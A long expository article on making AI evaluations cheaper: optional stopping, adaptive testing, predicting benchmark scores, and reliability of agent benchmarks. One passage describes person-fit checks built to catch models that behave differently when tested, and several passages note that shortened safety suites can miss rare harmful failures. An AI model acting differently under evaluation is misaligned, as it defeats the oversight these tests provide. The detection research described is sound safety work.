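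Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring (pass/fail, a 0–10 rubric and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten repeats, or about 2,000 planned attempts. He let every run finish and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

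Runs with continuous scores saved the most because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. They needed 54 to 142 attempts, while the pass/fail runs needed roughly 320 to 820.

The percentages saved depend heavily on how many attempts the evaluator originally planned. If they had planned to run the 200 items once each, none of the pass/fail runs would have reached the stopping point, and the saving would have been zero. Pilditch also checked ordinary samples of the same size. Their average pass/fail score over 100 random orderings differed from the full result by at most 1.7 points. An evaluator who had guessed the right number of attempts in advance would have done just as well. Using optstop avoids the guess, which is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know how variable the results will be.

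The intervals are less reliable than the scores. In simulations, Pilditch's 94% intervals for pass/fail results contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He stresses that the method guarantees that an interval will be narrow, but not that it will contain the true value 94% of the time.

AISI suggests adopting optstop in three stages. In *post hoc* mode, the evaluator applies it to a finished evaluation and checks that the estimate at the stopping point matches the full one. In *shadow* mode, a new evaluation runs in full while optstop reports where it would have stopped. In *live* mode, optstop ends the run. The first two modes don't shorten the run, but they let the evaluator check whether live mode is safe for a particular benchmark.

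### Stopping on a favourable result

Stopping a test when the score looks good biases the score upward. Suppose a model passes a task half the time. The evaluator stops after one attempt if it passes and otherwise gives the model a second attempt. Half of these tests end with a score of 100%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 0%, so the average score is 62.5%.

The statistical paper *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) calls a stopping rule *optimistic* if higher results would trigger it sooner. A common case is a test that ends as soon as the average reaches a set threshold. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) notes that the final average is then always biased upwards. A developer who keeps adding safety questions until the score reaches 95% uses such a rule. The average is biased downwards if a developer ends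 a test of hacking skills after an unusually long run of failures.

Stopping at the first success is fine if the claim is only that the model can do the task. The success rate up to that point is not a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds.

Repeated checking also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. If an evaluator computes a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals wide enough that, with the stated probability, every one of them contains the true score. The evaluator can then stop at any time, for any reason, without invalidating the interval.

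Stopping when the estimate is precise enough is much safer than stopping when the score looks good, but precision still depends partly on the score. The interval around a pass rate is narrowest near 0% and 100%, so an unlucky run of failures can both lower the estimate and narrow the interval enough to end the test.

### Drawbacks of giving each model its own test

In ATLAS, the tests of different models shared only 11% to 23% of their items. When two models take different items, the evaluator can't use a paired comparison, which would cancel much of the random error. The comparison then depends on the item bank to put both tests on the same scale. Adaptive tests also have to run one item after another, so they save little time if each task takes an agent several hours and the evaluator could have run them all at once.

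The item bank goes out of date as well. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on later ones. The average gap in accuracy rose from about 3.3 points with a random split of the models to 4.4 with the split by date, and the error in ability rose by roughly 40%. A much stronger model would probably do worse. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item no source model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. The adaptive test gives a new frontier model those items right away, but their difficulty ratings don't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones.

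Adaptive tests can still rank unfamiliar models more accurately than fixed subsets do. Balkır and colleagues ranked three models from families missing from the calibration data. On TruthfulQA, a fixed subset put them in nearly reverse order, while the adaptive test got the order mostly right.

For safety testing, a more serious problem is that the item that is most informative about a model's average safety may not test for its worst failure. Suppose ten items in a 1,000-item suite are requests for help with one particular poison, and every source model refuses all ten. Those items don't separate the source models, so preparing the item bank usually removes them. A new model that refuses everything except those requests then gets an excellent result on the adaptive test. It would also score 99% on the full suite, but the records would include the ten failures.

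Evaluators can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of items from each category, as Li and colleagues recommend, and by always running the items they consider critical. They can also check whether a model's answers fit its estimated ability, because a model with an ordinary score may still fail easy items and pass hard ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this check, called *person-fit*, to look for models that behave differently when tested. They instructed models to be especially cautious during an evaluation and ran them on 196 HarmBench items. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, the check flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour in only one category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with its past ability flagged 84% of the runs in which it was cautious throughout.

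Person-fit checks need items that the model should clearly pass or clearly fail. A purely adaptive test favors items the model has about a 50% chance of passing, where a pass and a failure are equally unsurprising, so the check has almost nothing to detect. An evaluator who wants to use the check has to add some items that the adaptive method would leave out as uninformative.

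## Leaving out whole benchmarks

Even if every benchmark is short, an evaluator may still have dozens to set up and run. The developers of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 each reported scores on 40 or more. The evaluator can instead run a few and use earlier models' results to predict the scores on the rest. This often works because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others.

### Why a few scores predict the rest

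Suppose three older models and a new one, D, have these scores:

| | Science | Maths | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 36 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 52 |
| Model D | 55 | 60 | ? |

Among the older models, every 10 extra points in science come with 20 in maths and 16 in coding. D is halfway between B and C in science and maths, so its coding score should be about 44.

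Every score in the table fits the formula

> *c* + *s* × *l*

where *c* is the benchmark's baseline (here A's score), *l* is how strongly the benchmark responds to a model's strength, and *s* is that strength. The strengths are 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 1.5 for D. With the baselines subtracted, mathematicians would call this a table of rank one, because a single product reproduces it. A second product, *t* × *k*, could describe whether a model leans towards coding or maths. The table would then have rank two, and the evaluator would need at least two of D's scores to place it. A table is *low-rank* if a few such products reproduce it closely.

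The estimate of 44 relies on D following the older models' pattern. If D's developer had trained it heavily on code, D could score 70 in coding with the same science and maths scores.

Real score tables come close to this pattern, but how close depends on the benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that one number per configuration accounted for 79% of the variance. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), explaining 90% of the variance took two numbers per model for the 57 subjects of MMLU, but eight for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

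*SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) looked for the smallest set of datasets on which models' win rates against each other correlated at 0.95 or higher with their win rates on the full suite. One dataset was enough for MMLU, but BigBenchLite needed 21 of its 74. Random selection needed on average about 2 for MMLU and 25 for BigBenchLite, so careful selection saved only a few datasets.

Some of the redundancy comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date explained half the variance in the main factor. Correlations across several years of models may therefore be a poor guide to how two models released in the same month differ.

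### Predicting scores from public results

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the 11,172 cells had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the others:

1. It converts each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale.
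2. It describes each score as an overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and two products like those above. It picks the values that best fit the known scores, with a penalty for large products.
3. It calculates the missing scores from these values and converts them back to percentages.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction. Part of the error comes from the data, because developers test their models in different ways. A change of testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

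A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress learned only from older models, of which there were between 23 and 59. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. These are the median errors in points, with four of the models as examples:

| | 1 score revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
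| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 27 models | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 known scores) | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 (67) | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (65) | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 Beta (21) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

The errors in the last column are too low because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores, so with 10 of them set to zero error, the median is the smallest error among the 11 scores that BenchPress had to predict. The zeros matter least for the models with the most known scores, which had errors of 4 to 6 points even with 10 scores revealed.

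The method also needs older models that resemble the new one. BenchPress predicted scores for the newest third of the models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that a method based on scaling laws is better suited to a model stronger than all earlier ones. Item-level predictions fail in the same situation.

### Which benchmarks are hard to predict

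Zeng and Papailiopoulos also matched each benchmark with the one other benchmark that best predicted its scores. The median correlation within these pairs was 0.97. The weakest correlations were 0.62, for a suite of safety tests, and 0.68, for MRCR, a test of finding information in long texts. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, had a negative correlation with its best predictor (−0.79), so models that did better on that predictor tended to do worse on HealthBench.

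Many of the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because for some pairs of benchmarks only five models have scores on both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.85 in either direction. Someone who searches through 20 unrelated candidates has roughly a three in four chance of finding at least one correlation that strong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests search agents. The two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.99, but it comes from five leading models that mostly differ in overall strength.

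BenchPress made larger errors on benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models or no close correlation with another benchmark. Its 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide, so if it predicts a score of 60%, the actual score is probably between 46% and 74%. Such a prediction can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it is rarely precise enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

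Evaluators can predict missing scores more accurately if they have models' stored answers as well as their scores. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared the text of models' answers to find similar models. Combining this with a low-rank method reduced prediction error by up to 28%.

### Choosing benchmarks that cover the others

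If an evaluator can afford five benchmarks, which should they be? Smola recommends choosing the set that maximises

> Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *rᵢⱼ*

where *j* runs over all benchmarks, *i* over the chosen ones, and *rᵢⱼ* is the correlation between their scores, with negative values set to zero. As in Yao and colleagues' method for choosing items, each benchmark counts through its closest match among the chosen ones. Of three nearly identical chemistry tests, the rule picks one, because the others would add almost nothing. The sum is *submodular*, which means that each addition helps less as the set grows. This property is the source of the 63% guarantee for adding the best candidate at each step.

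Smola compared this rule with several others, including one that maximises entropy by adding the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst. That benchmark is often an outlier, so its scores are little help in predicting any other test. The coverage rule predicted the remaining scores at least as well as the entropy rule on all 11 score tables, allowing for random error.

He measured accuracy with *R*², the share of the variance in scores that the predictions explain. An *R*² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the older models' average, and 0.75 means that the typical error is half as large as with that average. These are the results for five benchmarks chosen by the coverage rule:

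| Score table | Random split of models | Later models | Later models, relative to their own average | Unseen model families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| HELM Lite | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.96 | 0.37 |

For the two middle columns, Smola chose the benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of models released later. Measured accuracy hardly drops, and on Epoch AI's data it improves, but a method gets credit here for predicting that newer models tend to score higher as a group. Smola removed this credit by comparing the predictions with the newer models' own average, which nobody knows in advance. On Epoch AI's data, with models split at January 2025, the predictions were then worse than giving every new model that average. They captured the general progress but not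 the differences between the new models.

Leaving out a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, also reduced accuracy on most tables. The loss was small on MMLU, where *R*² fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and largest on HELM Lite. In an earlier version of the MTEB table, *R*² ranged from 0.32 to 0.87 across families, so the average is a poor guide to how well the method will work for a new developer's models.

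Careful selection also needs enough data. On an earlier BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, none of Smola's rules was significantly better than choosing at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1). They report a median error of 3.9 points, but they chose and tested the five on the same scores, so their list may work less well for new models.

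The number of questions in each subject also matters. When selection was limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, the coverage rule had an *R*² of 0.37 if it ignored subject size and 0.84 if it took size into account. Random selection had an *R*² of 0.71.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 items

An evaluator can combine both kinds of cuts by running a few items from some tasks and predicting the scores on others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) introduces WILD, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains the results of 65 models on each of 109,564 items, from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks.

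They fitted an IRT model with one general ability and three more specific ones to 55 of the models. Each of the other ten then took an adaptive test, with items selected to improve predictions for tasks that model never took. After 16 items, the average error on 112 such tasks was under 7 percentage points. Favoring items that use few tokens reduced the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

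Increasing the number of items from 16 to 128 reduced the error only from just under 7 points to just under 6, whereas random error would have shrunk by nearly two thirds. Some of the remaining error comes from the scores being predicted, because each task's score is an average over only 128 items. The rest probably reflects differences between models that four abilities don't capture.

The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The other 55 models had already been run on every item in them, so the method already had data on how those tasks relate to the rest. The tasks were also split at random, so one MMLU subject could be among the known tasks and a similar one among the tasks to predict. Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random too, not by date or strength, and left reasoning models out of the main analysis. The result therefore applies best to another model of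 the same general kind, on tasks that many such models have already completed.

### Predictable doesn't mean unnecessary

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that a benchmark can still be needed when other scores predict it well, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. They point out that running the benchmark can show where a model fails and whether the model may have seen the test data before.

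Safety testing gives a stronger reason to keep a benchmark whose results can usually be predicted. Suppose that 99 of 100 models score within 4 points of their predicted result on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and one scores 40 points above it. The median error is at most 4 points, and the one exception raises the average error by less than half a point. The benchmark looks redundant by these usual measures, even though the evaluator runs it to find models like that one.

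Two benchmarks can be redundant because their scores were correlated across past models, or because they test the same thing. LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects are redundant in both ways, since their scores have a correlation of about 0.99 and both check long answers for false statements. GDPval and WideSearch have about the same correlation across the few models tested on both, but GDPval tests professional work and WideSearch tests web search. An evaluator therefore has to look at the questions to tell whether two benchmarks test the same thing.

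This matters when a developer changes one skill without changing the others. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data or train a model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. The model's science and maths scores could stay the same, and any prediction based on them would miss the change. Safety behaviours are especially likely to diverge from other scores, since they depend on what the developer trained the model to refuse as well as on its general capability. Even two safety scores can move in opposite directions, as HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard did in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results.

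Statistical tests of whether a benchmark measures something separate can also disagree. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks test professional work or tool use. They didn't form a factor of their own, which suggests that one general score covers them. But three factors predicted about 4% more of the variance in their scores than one factor did. This advantage appeared with linear methods and reversed with decision-tree methods, so it is weak evidence for separate skills. The result still shows that an evaluator shouldn't drop a benchmark just because it has no factor of its own.

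A selection also covers only the kinds of benchmarks that the evaluator used to make it. When Smola left out one type of MTEB task, the chosen benchmarks predicted that type no better than random ones did. The coverage rule also tends to skip any benchmark that resembles no other, even though the rest can't predict its score. Smola suggests putting mandatory benchmarks into the set first, using the rule to choose the others, and running the full suite from time to time. The full runs also guard against developers optimising their models for the few benchmarks still in use.

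For the remaining benchmarks, a short random sample is often a better substitute than a prediction. At 70% accuracy, about 31 random items give a 90% margin of error of ±13.5 points, the same as BenchPress's typical interval. The sample measures the new model directly, so it doesn't matter whether that model resembles earlier ones. Prediction saves the most when even 31 items are expensive to run, as they can be on agent benchmarks.

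## Cutting tasks in evaluations of AI agents

Agent benchmarks start with far fewer tasks than a question-answering benchmark with 5,000 items, which still has 500 after a 90% cut. The nine agent benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have between 33 and 307 tasks each, and six of them have 102 or fewer. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard error of its score is 7.5 percentage points with 45 tasks and 13 percentage points with 15.

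Each task also costs much more to run. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga reports that the median run of 50 SWE-bench tasks on that leaderboard cost $163, or about $3 a task. Full runs are therefore scarce, which leaves much less data for methods that learn from past results. The study's seven benchmarks from the leaderboard had results from only 13 to 38 agents each, while Maia Polo and colleagues had results from 395 models for MMLU.

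An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, so an evaluator who tests two models in one scaffold can't tell whether the winner is the better model or just suits that scaffold better. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62% through a direct connection and 76% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. At medium effort the order reversed, with 76% for the direct connection and 68% for Codex. The test had only 50 tasks, so the reversal could be chance.

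### Splitting a score into its sources

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972, separates the variation in test scores by source. An evaluator can then calculate how much each change to the test would help. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to agent leaderboards in October 2026. If every model attempts *t* tasks in each of *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is

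> *V*ₘ/(*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₛ/*s* + *V*ᵣ/(*t* × *s*))

Each *V* is a variance:

- *V*ₘ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.
- *V*ₘₜ comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks. It averages out over more tasks.
- *V*ₘₛ comes from models working unusually well or badly in particular scaffolds. Only more scaffolds reduce it.
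- *V*ᵣ is the residual, which includes luck in a single run. It shrinks with the total number of runs.

A hard task or a weak scaffold lowers every model's score, so neither appears in the formula. This holds only if all the models are tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

Suppose that *V*ₘ and *V*ₘₜ are both 1, *V*ₘₛ is 0.5 and *V*ᵣ is 3.29. (The first three are invented. The last is π²/3, which Hardy and colleagues' statistical model for pass/fail results assumes.) With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability is

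> 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033) = 0.77

Other designs give:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.80 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 15 | 90 | 0.84 |

Dropping 35 of the 50 tasks lowers the result by 0.07, and adding any number of tasks raises it by at most 0.03. Using six scaffolds with 15 tasks each gives a better result than using two scaffolds with unlimited tasks, and takes fewer runs than using two scaffolds with 50 tasks each.

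### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy and colleagues studied 22 benchmarks. They estimated the variances separately for the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using nearly 30,000 runs from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They used the other 13 benchmarks, which had three to eight tasks each, only to check one of the results.

The reliability of ranking models is different from the reliability of ranking systems, which are particular combinations of a model and a scaffold. A ranking of systems should credit a model for working well in its scaffold, so scaffold differences count as real differences instead of noise.

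| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
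| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models most on τ-bench Airline, by about 0.10. The gain would be almost zero on Online Mind2Web, the benchmark with the second-largest number of tasks.

An evaluator can use the same numbers and formulas to estimate the effect of removing tasks. If GAIA kept only a tenth of its tasks, about 16, its reliability would fall from 0.99 to roughly 0.91 for systems and from 0.32 to about 0.27 for models. The short version would still rank systems fairly well, but both versions are poor guides to the underlying models.

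The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, only one model ran in both scaffolds, so the data provide very little evidence about how models and scaffolds interact. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models. For Online Mind2Web, they estimated this agreement at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Like any measure of reliability, these results also depend on which models an evaluator compares, and frontier models tend to have similar scores.

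Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-by-task results vary more between scaffolds than between models. A task that separates strong agents from weak ones in one scaffold may therefore separate them less well in another.

The theory takes a model's average performance across many scaffolds as the quantity to measure, but safety testers often want to know the best a model can do in any scaffold. They could try several scaffolds on a few tasks and then run the strongest one on the rest.

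Scores are less reliable than rankings. An easy set of tasks or a strong scaffold raises every model's score and can push a model over a threshold without changing its rank, so the formula for the reliability of scores has to count these shared shifts as errors. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the reliability of scores was close to zero on several benchmarks, even where adding tasks improved the ranking. A reduced suite that ranks agents well may be useless for deciding whether one of them can complete half of a set of hacking tasks.

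### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

Claims about agents' general ability are also subject to error because some models do unusually well on particular benchmarks. Evaluators can reduce this error by adding benchmarks, but not by adding tasks from the same benchmark.

In Hardy and colleagues' combined analysis, lasting differences between models had a variance of about 0.61. With one scaffold, differences specific to a benchmark had nearly as much variance, about 0.57, but averaging over nine benchmarks cuts this to 0.06. For the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. The 13 smaller benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

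Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running the same number of tasks from each benchmark would give comparable reliability for about $19,000, a saving of 60%. They also report a design with 14 tasks per benchmark that costs $8,144, a saving of 83%, but its target reliability is lower, at 0.71.

They checked this by drawing random tasks from the existing results 500 times and comparing the new ranking of models with the full one:

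| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation | Same model in first place | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, models still moved by an average of four places out of 54. The check also somewhat overstates how well the short version would work, because both rankings use the same recorded runs. If a model solved one of the 15 tasks by luck, it gets credit in both rankings. An evaluator who ran the 15 tasks again would get a slightly different ranking.

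Hardy and colleagues warn that agreement with the full ranking doesn't make that ranking valid. One reason for concern in their own data is that only nine of the 54 models were tested on every benchmark. A model that wasn't tested on the hard ones can have a high average as a result, and a random subset of the same results will reproduce that advantage.

They also compared the ranking from the leaderboard's plain average with models' results on four outside benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau was 0.46, which means about 27% of pairs of models were in a different order. A ranking that adjusted for the benchmarks and scaffolds each model used reached 0.79. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the differences was statistically conclusive. Still, an evaluator could match the plain average almost perfectly with a fraction of the tasks and end up with the worse of the two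 rankings.

### Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty

An evaluator who can't add benchmarks or scaffolds still has to choose which tasks to keep. In March 2026, Ndzomga proposed keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved, a rule that needs no regression or search. The reasoning is the same as in adaptive testing, where an item is most informative when a model has an even chance of passing it. A task with a 30% or 70% chance of being passed provides 84% of the maximum information, while one with a 5% chance provides 19%.

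Ndzomga tested the rule on Terminal-Bench and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, always choosing tasks without using the results of the agents under test. On seven of the eight, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It didn't work on the eighth, SciCode, because only about four tasks were in the range.

Changing the scaffold reduced the accuracy of predicted scores much more than the accuracy of rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation fell from 0.95 for a new agent to 0.92 when its scaffold was also new, while the *R*² of the predicted scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation with new scaffolds stayed above 0.90, but *R*² was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score.

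A better scaffold, like a stronger model, may let an agent solve hard tasks that no past agent solved. A prediction from the medium tasks can't account for these successes, so the predicted score is too low. But a better scaffold usually helps on the medium tasks too, so the agent still ranks above weaker ones.

The change of scaffold probably doesn't explain the whole drop in *R*². When Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents, without deliberately changing the scaffold, *R*² was even lower, at 0.54. On the smaller benchmarks, a fifth is only three to eight agents. If those agents happen to have similar scores, even small errors give a low *R*².

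The rule's advantage over random selection varies a lot. The table shows average rank correlations for the same number of tasks, sorted by how strongly agents' results on different tasks correlate with each other:

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Correlation between tasks | Medium difficulty | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
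| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The rule helped on the three benchmarks where results on one task are least useful for predicting results on another. On the other four, randomly chosen tasks did about as well as the rule on average. A single random draw can still be bad, and the worst one on USACO had a correlation of 0.70.

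Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest tasks. Choosing the easiest tasks worked almost as well as choosing medium ones (0.89 against 0.91 across all the tests), while choosing the hardest gave 0.64. A task that every agent fails does not help rank them.

But those are also the tasks on which a much stronger agent would first stand out. Ndzomga found that the selected tasks became less suitable as new agents arrived, and advises running the full evaluation after any large jump in capability. In safety tests, the rule drops harmful requests that nearly every past agent refused, a weakness it shares with adaptive testing.

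The procedure first requires running some agents on every task. Ndzomga considers five to ten agents enough for a first selection and about 15 enough for a stable one. Pass rates from ten agents are rough estimates, so a task with a true pass rate of 20% has about a 32% chance of a measured rate in the 30% to 70% range.

### Small versions of agent benchmarks

Some developers publish a fixed short version of their benchmark. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and resisting a colleague who wants to skip a safety check. For users who need a cheaper test, it offers a short version with 40 tasks, five for each aspect, which takes 17% of the runs. The developers chose these tasks one at a time, each time adding the one that best helped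 the short version reproduce the full score.

Across the 25 model configurations they tested, the short version had a Kendall's tau of 0.94 with the full ranking. But they had used those same configurations to choose the tasks. In a fairer test, they chose tasks using half of the configurations and scored the other half, repeating this 40 times:

| 40 tasks | Kendall's tau | Average estimation gap |
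| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 0.89 | 3.3 points |
| Random, five per aspect | 0.88 | 3.5 points |

Choosing the tasks carefully gained almost nothing. The test may even have slightly favoured the careful choice, because six of the models appeared twice, at different levels of reasoning effort, so some models were in both halves. Wu and colleagues conclude that any balanced subset of this size preserves most of the ranking. Overall scores ranged from 19% to 82%, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach. Several of the leading models differ by less than the average gap between the short and full versions' scores.

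Five tasks are also too few to report a score for one aspect of teamwork. If a model solves half of all such tasks and always gives the same result on a given task, the standard error of a five-task score is 22 points. Losing these scores is a serious problem because models with similar overall scores often had different strengths, which an evaluator choosing a teammate for a particular job would want to know.

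Some benchmarks can be cut much further than others. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of each of four computer-use benchmarks that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results. They described each task by which agents had succeeded on it, then searched for a subset with the same mix of patterns of success as the full benchmark. OSWorld needed 50 of its 295 tasks, CUA-World 26 of 143 and MyPCBench 38 of 184. OSWorld 2.0, which has longer and harder tasks, needed 52 of 63. An 80% cut, which worked for OSWorld, would leave OSWorld 2.0 with only about 13 tasks.

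### Repeats or tasks

An agent's result on a single task is noisy. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, each model attempted the main version of every task three times, and all three attempts received the same verdict in only 79% of cases. The errors mostly cancelled out in the overall scores, and scores based on one attempt per task correlated at 0.98 or higher with those based on another. Each task also has two control versions, so making one attempt instead of three would reduce the runs per task from five to three, which cuts the evaluation by 40% without removing any task.

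Suppose an evaluator can run only a fifth of Terminal-Bench's 445 attempts, and the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the 89 tasks, as in Miller's example. One attempt at every task estimates the agent's average success rate on those tasks with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for five attempts at each of 18 randomly chosen tasks. The evaluator should therefore cut repeats before tasks, unless the claim is about how consistent the agent is.

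Repeating runs also can't make up for having few tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 91% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. If those tasks were a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of one run would be about 4.1 points. Averaging all five runs would lower it only to about 3.8, because the choice of tasks causes most of the error. Running 250 different tasks once each would lower the standard error to 1.8.

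For ranking models, more scaffolds can be worth more than either. In the earlier example with two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability was 0.77. Doubling the number of runs changes it as follows:

- A second attempt at every task raises it to at most 0.78.
- Another 50 tasks also raise it to 0.78.
- Another two scaffolds raise it to 0.86.

The first figure assumes that the whole residual is chance variation between runs. Hardy and colleagues couldn't measure how much of the residual comes from chance, because few runs in their data were repeats.

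## Giving the model less computation per task

An evaluator can also keep every task, benchmark and repeat but allow the model fewer tokens, steps or minutes per task. Attempts that reach the limit count as failures, which biases the score downwards.

Suppose an attempt would need *T* tokens to succeed, and the evaluator stops it at *C*. As *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets out, the evaluator then observes only the smaller of the two numbers. A stopped attempt shows that *T* is larger than *C* but not by how much, and it may be infinite. The measured score is

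> *F*(*C*) = the share of attempts with *T* ≤ *C*

This share can only rise as the limit grows.

### How a small budget can hide a difference

Take two invented models on 100 tasks:

| Token budget per task | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| 3 million | 32% | 34% |
| 10 million | 34% | 48% |
| 30 million | 34% | 60% |
| 100 million | 34% | 64% |

With a limit of 1 million tokens per task, the models tie, and testing them on 10,000 more tasks of the same kind would only confirm the tie. Model B can solve about twice as many of the tasks as the other model, but most of its extra successes take more than 1 million tokens.

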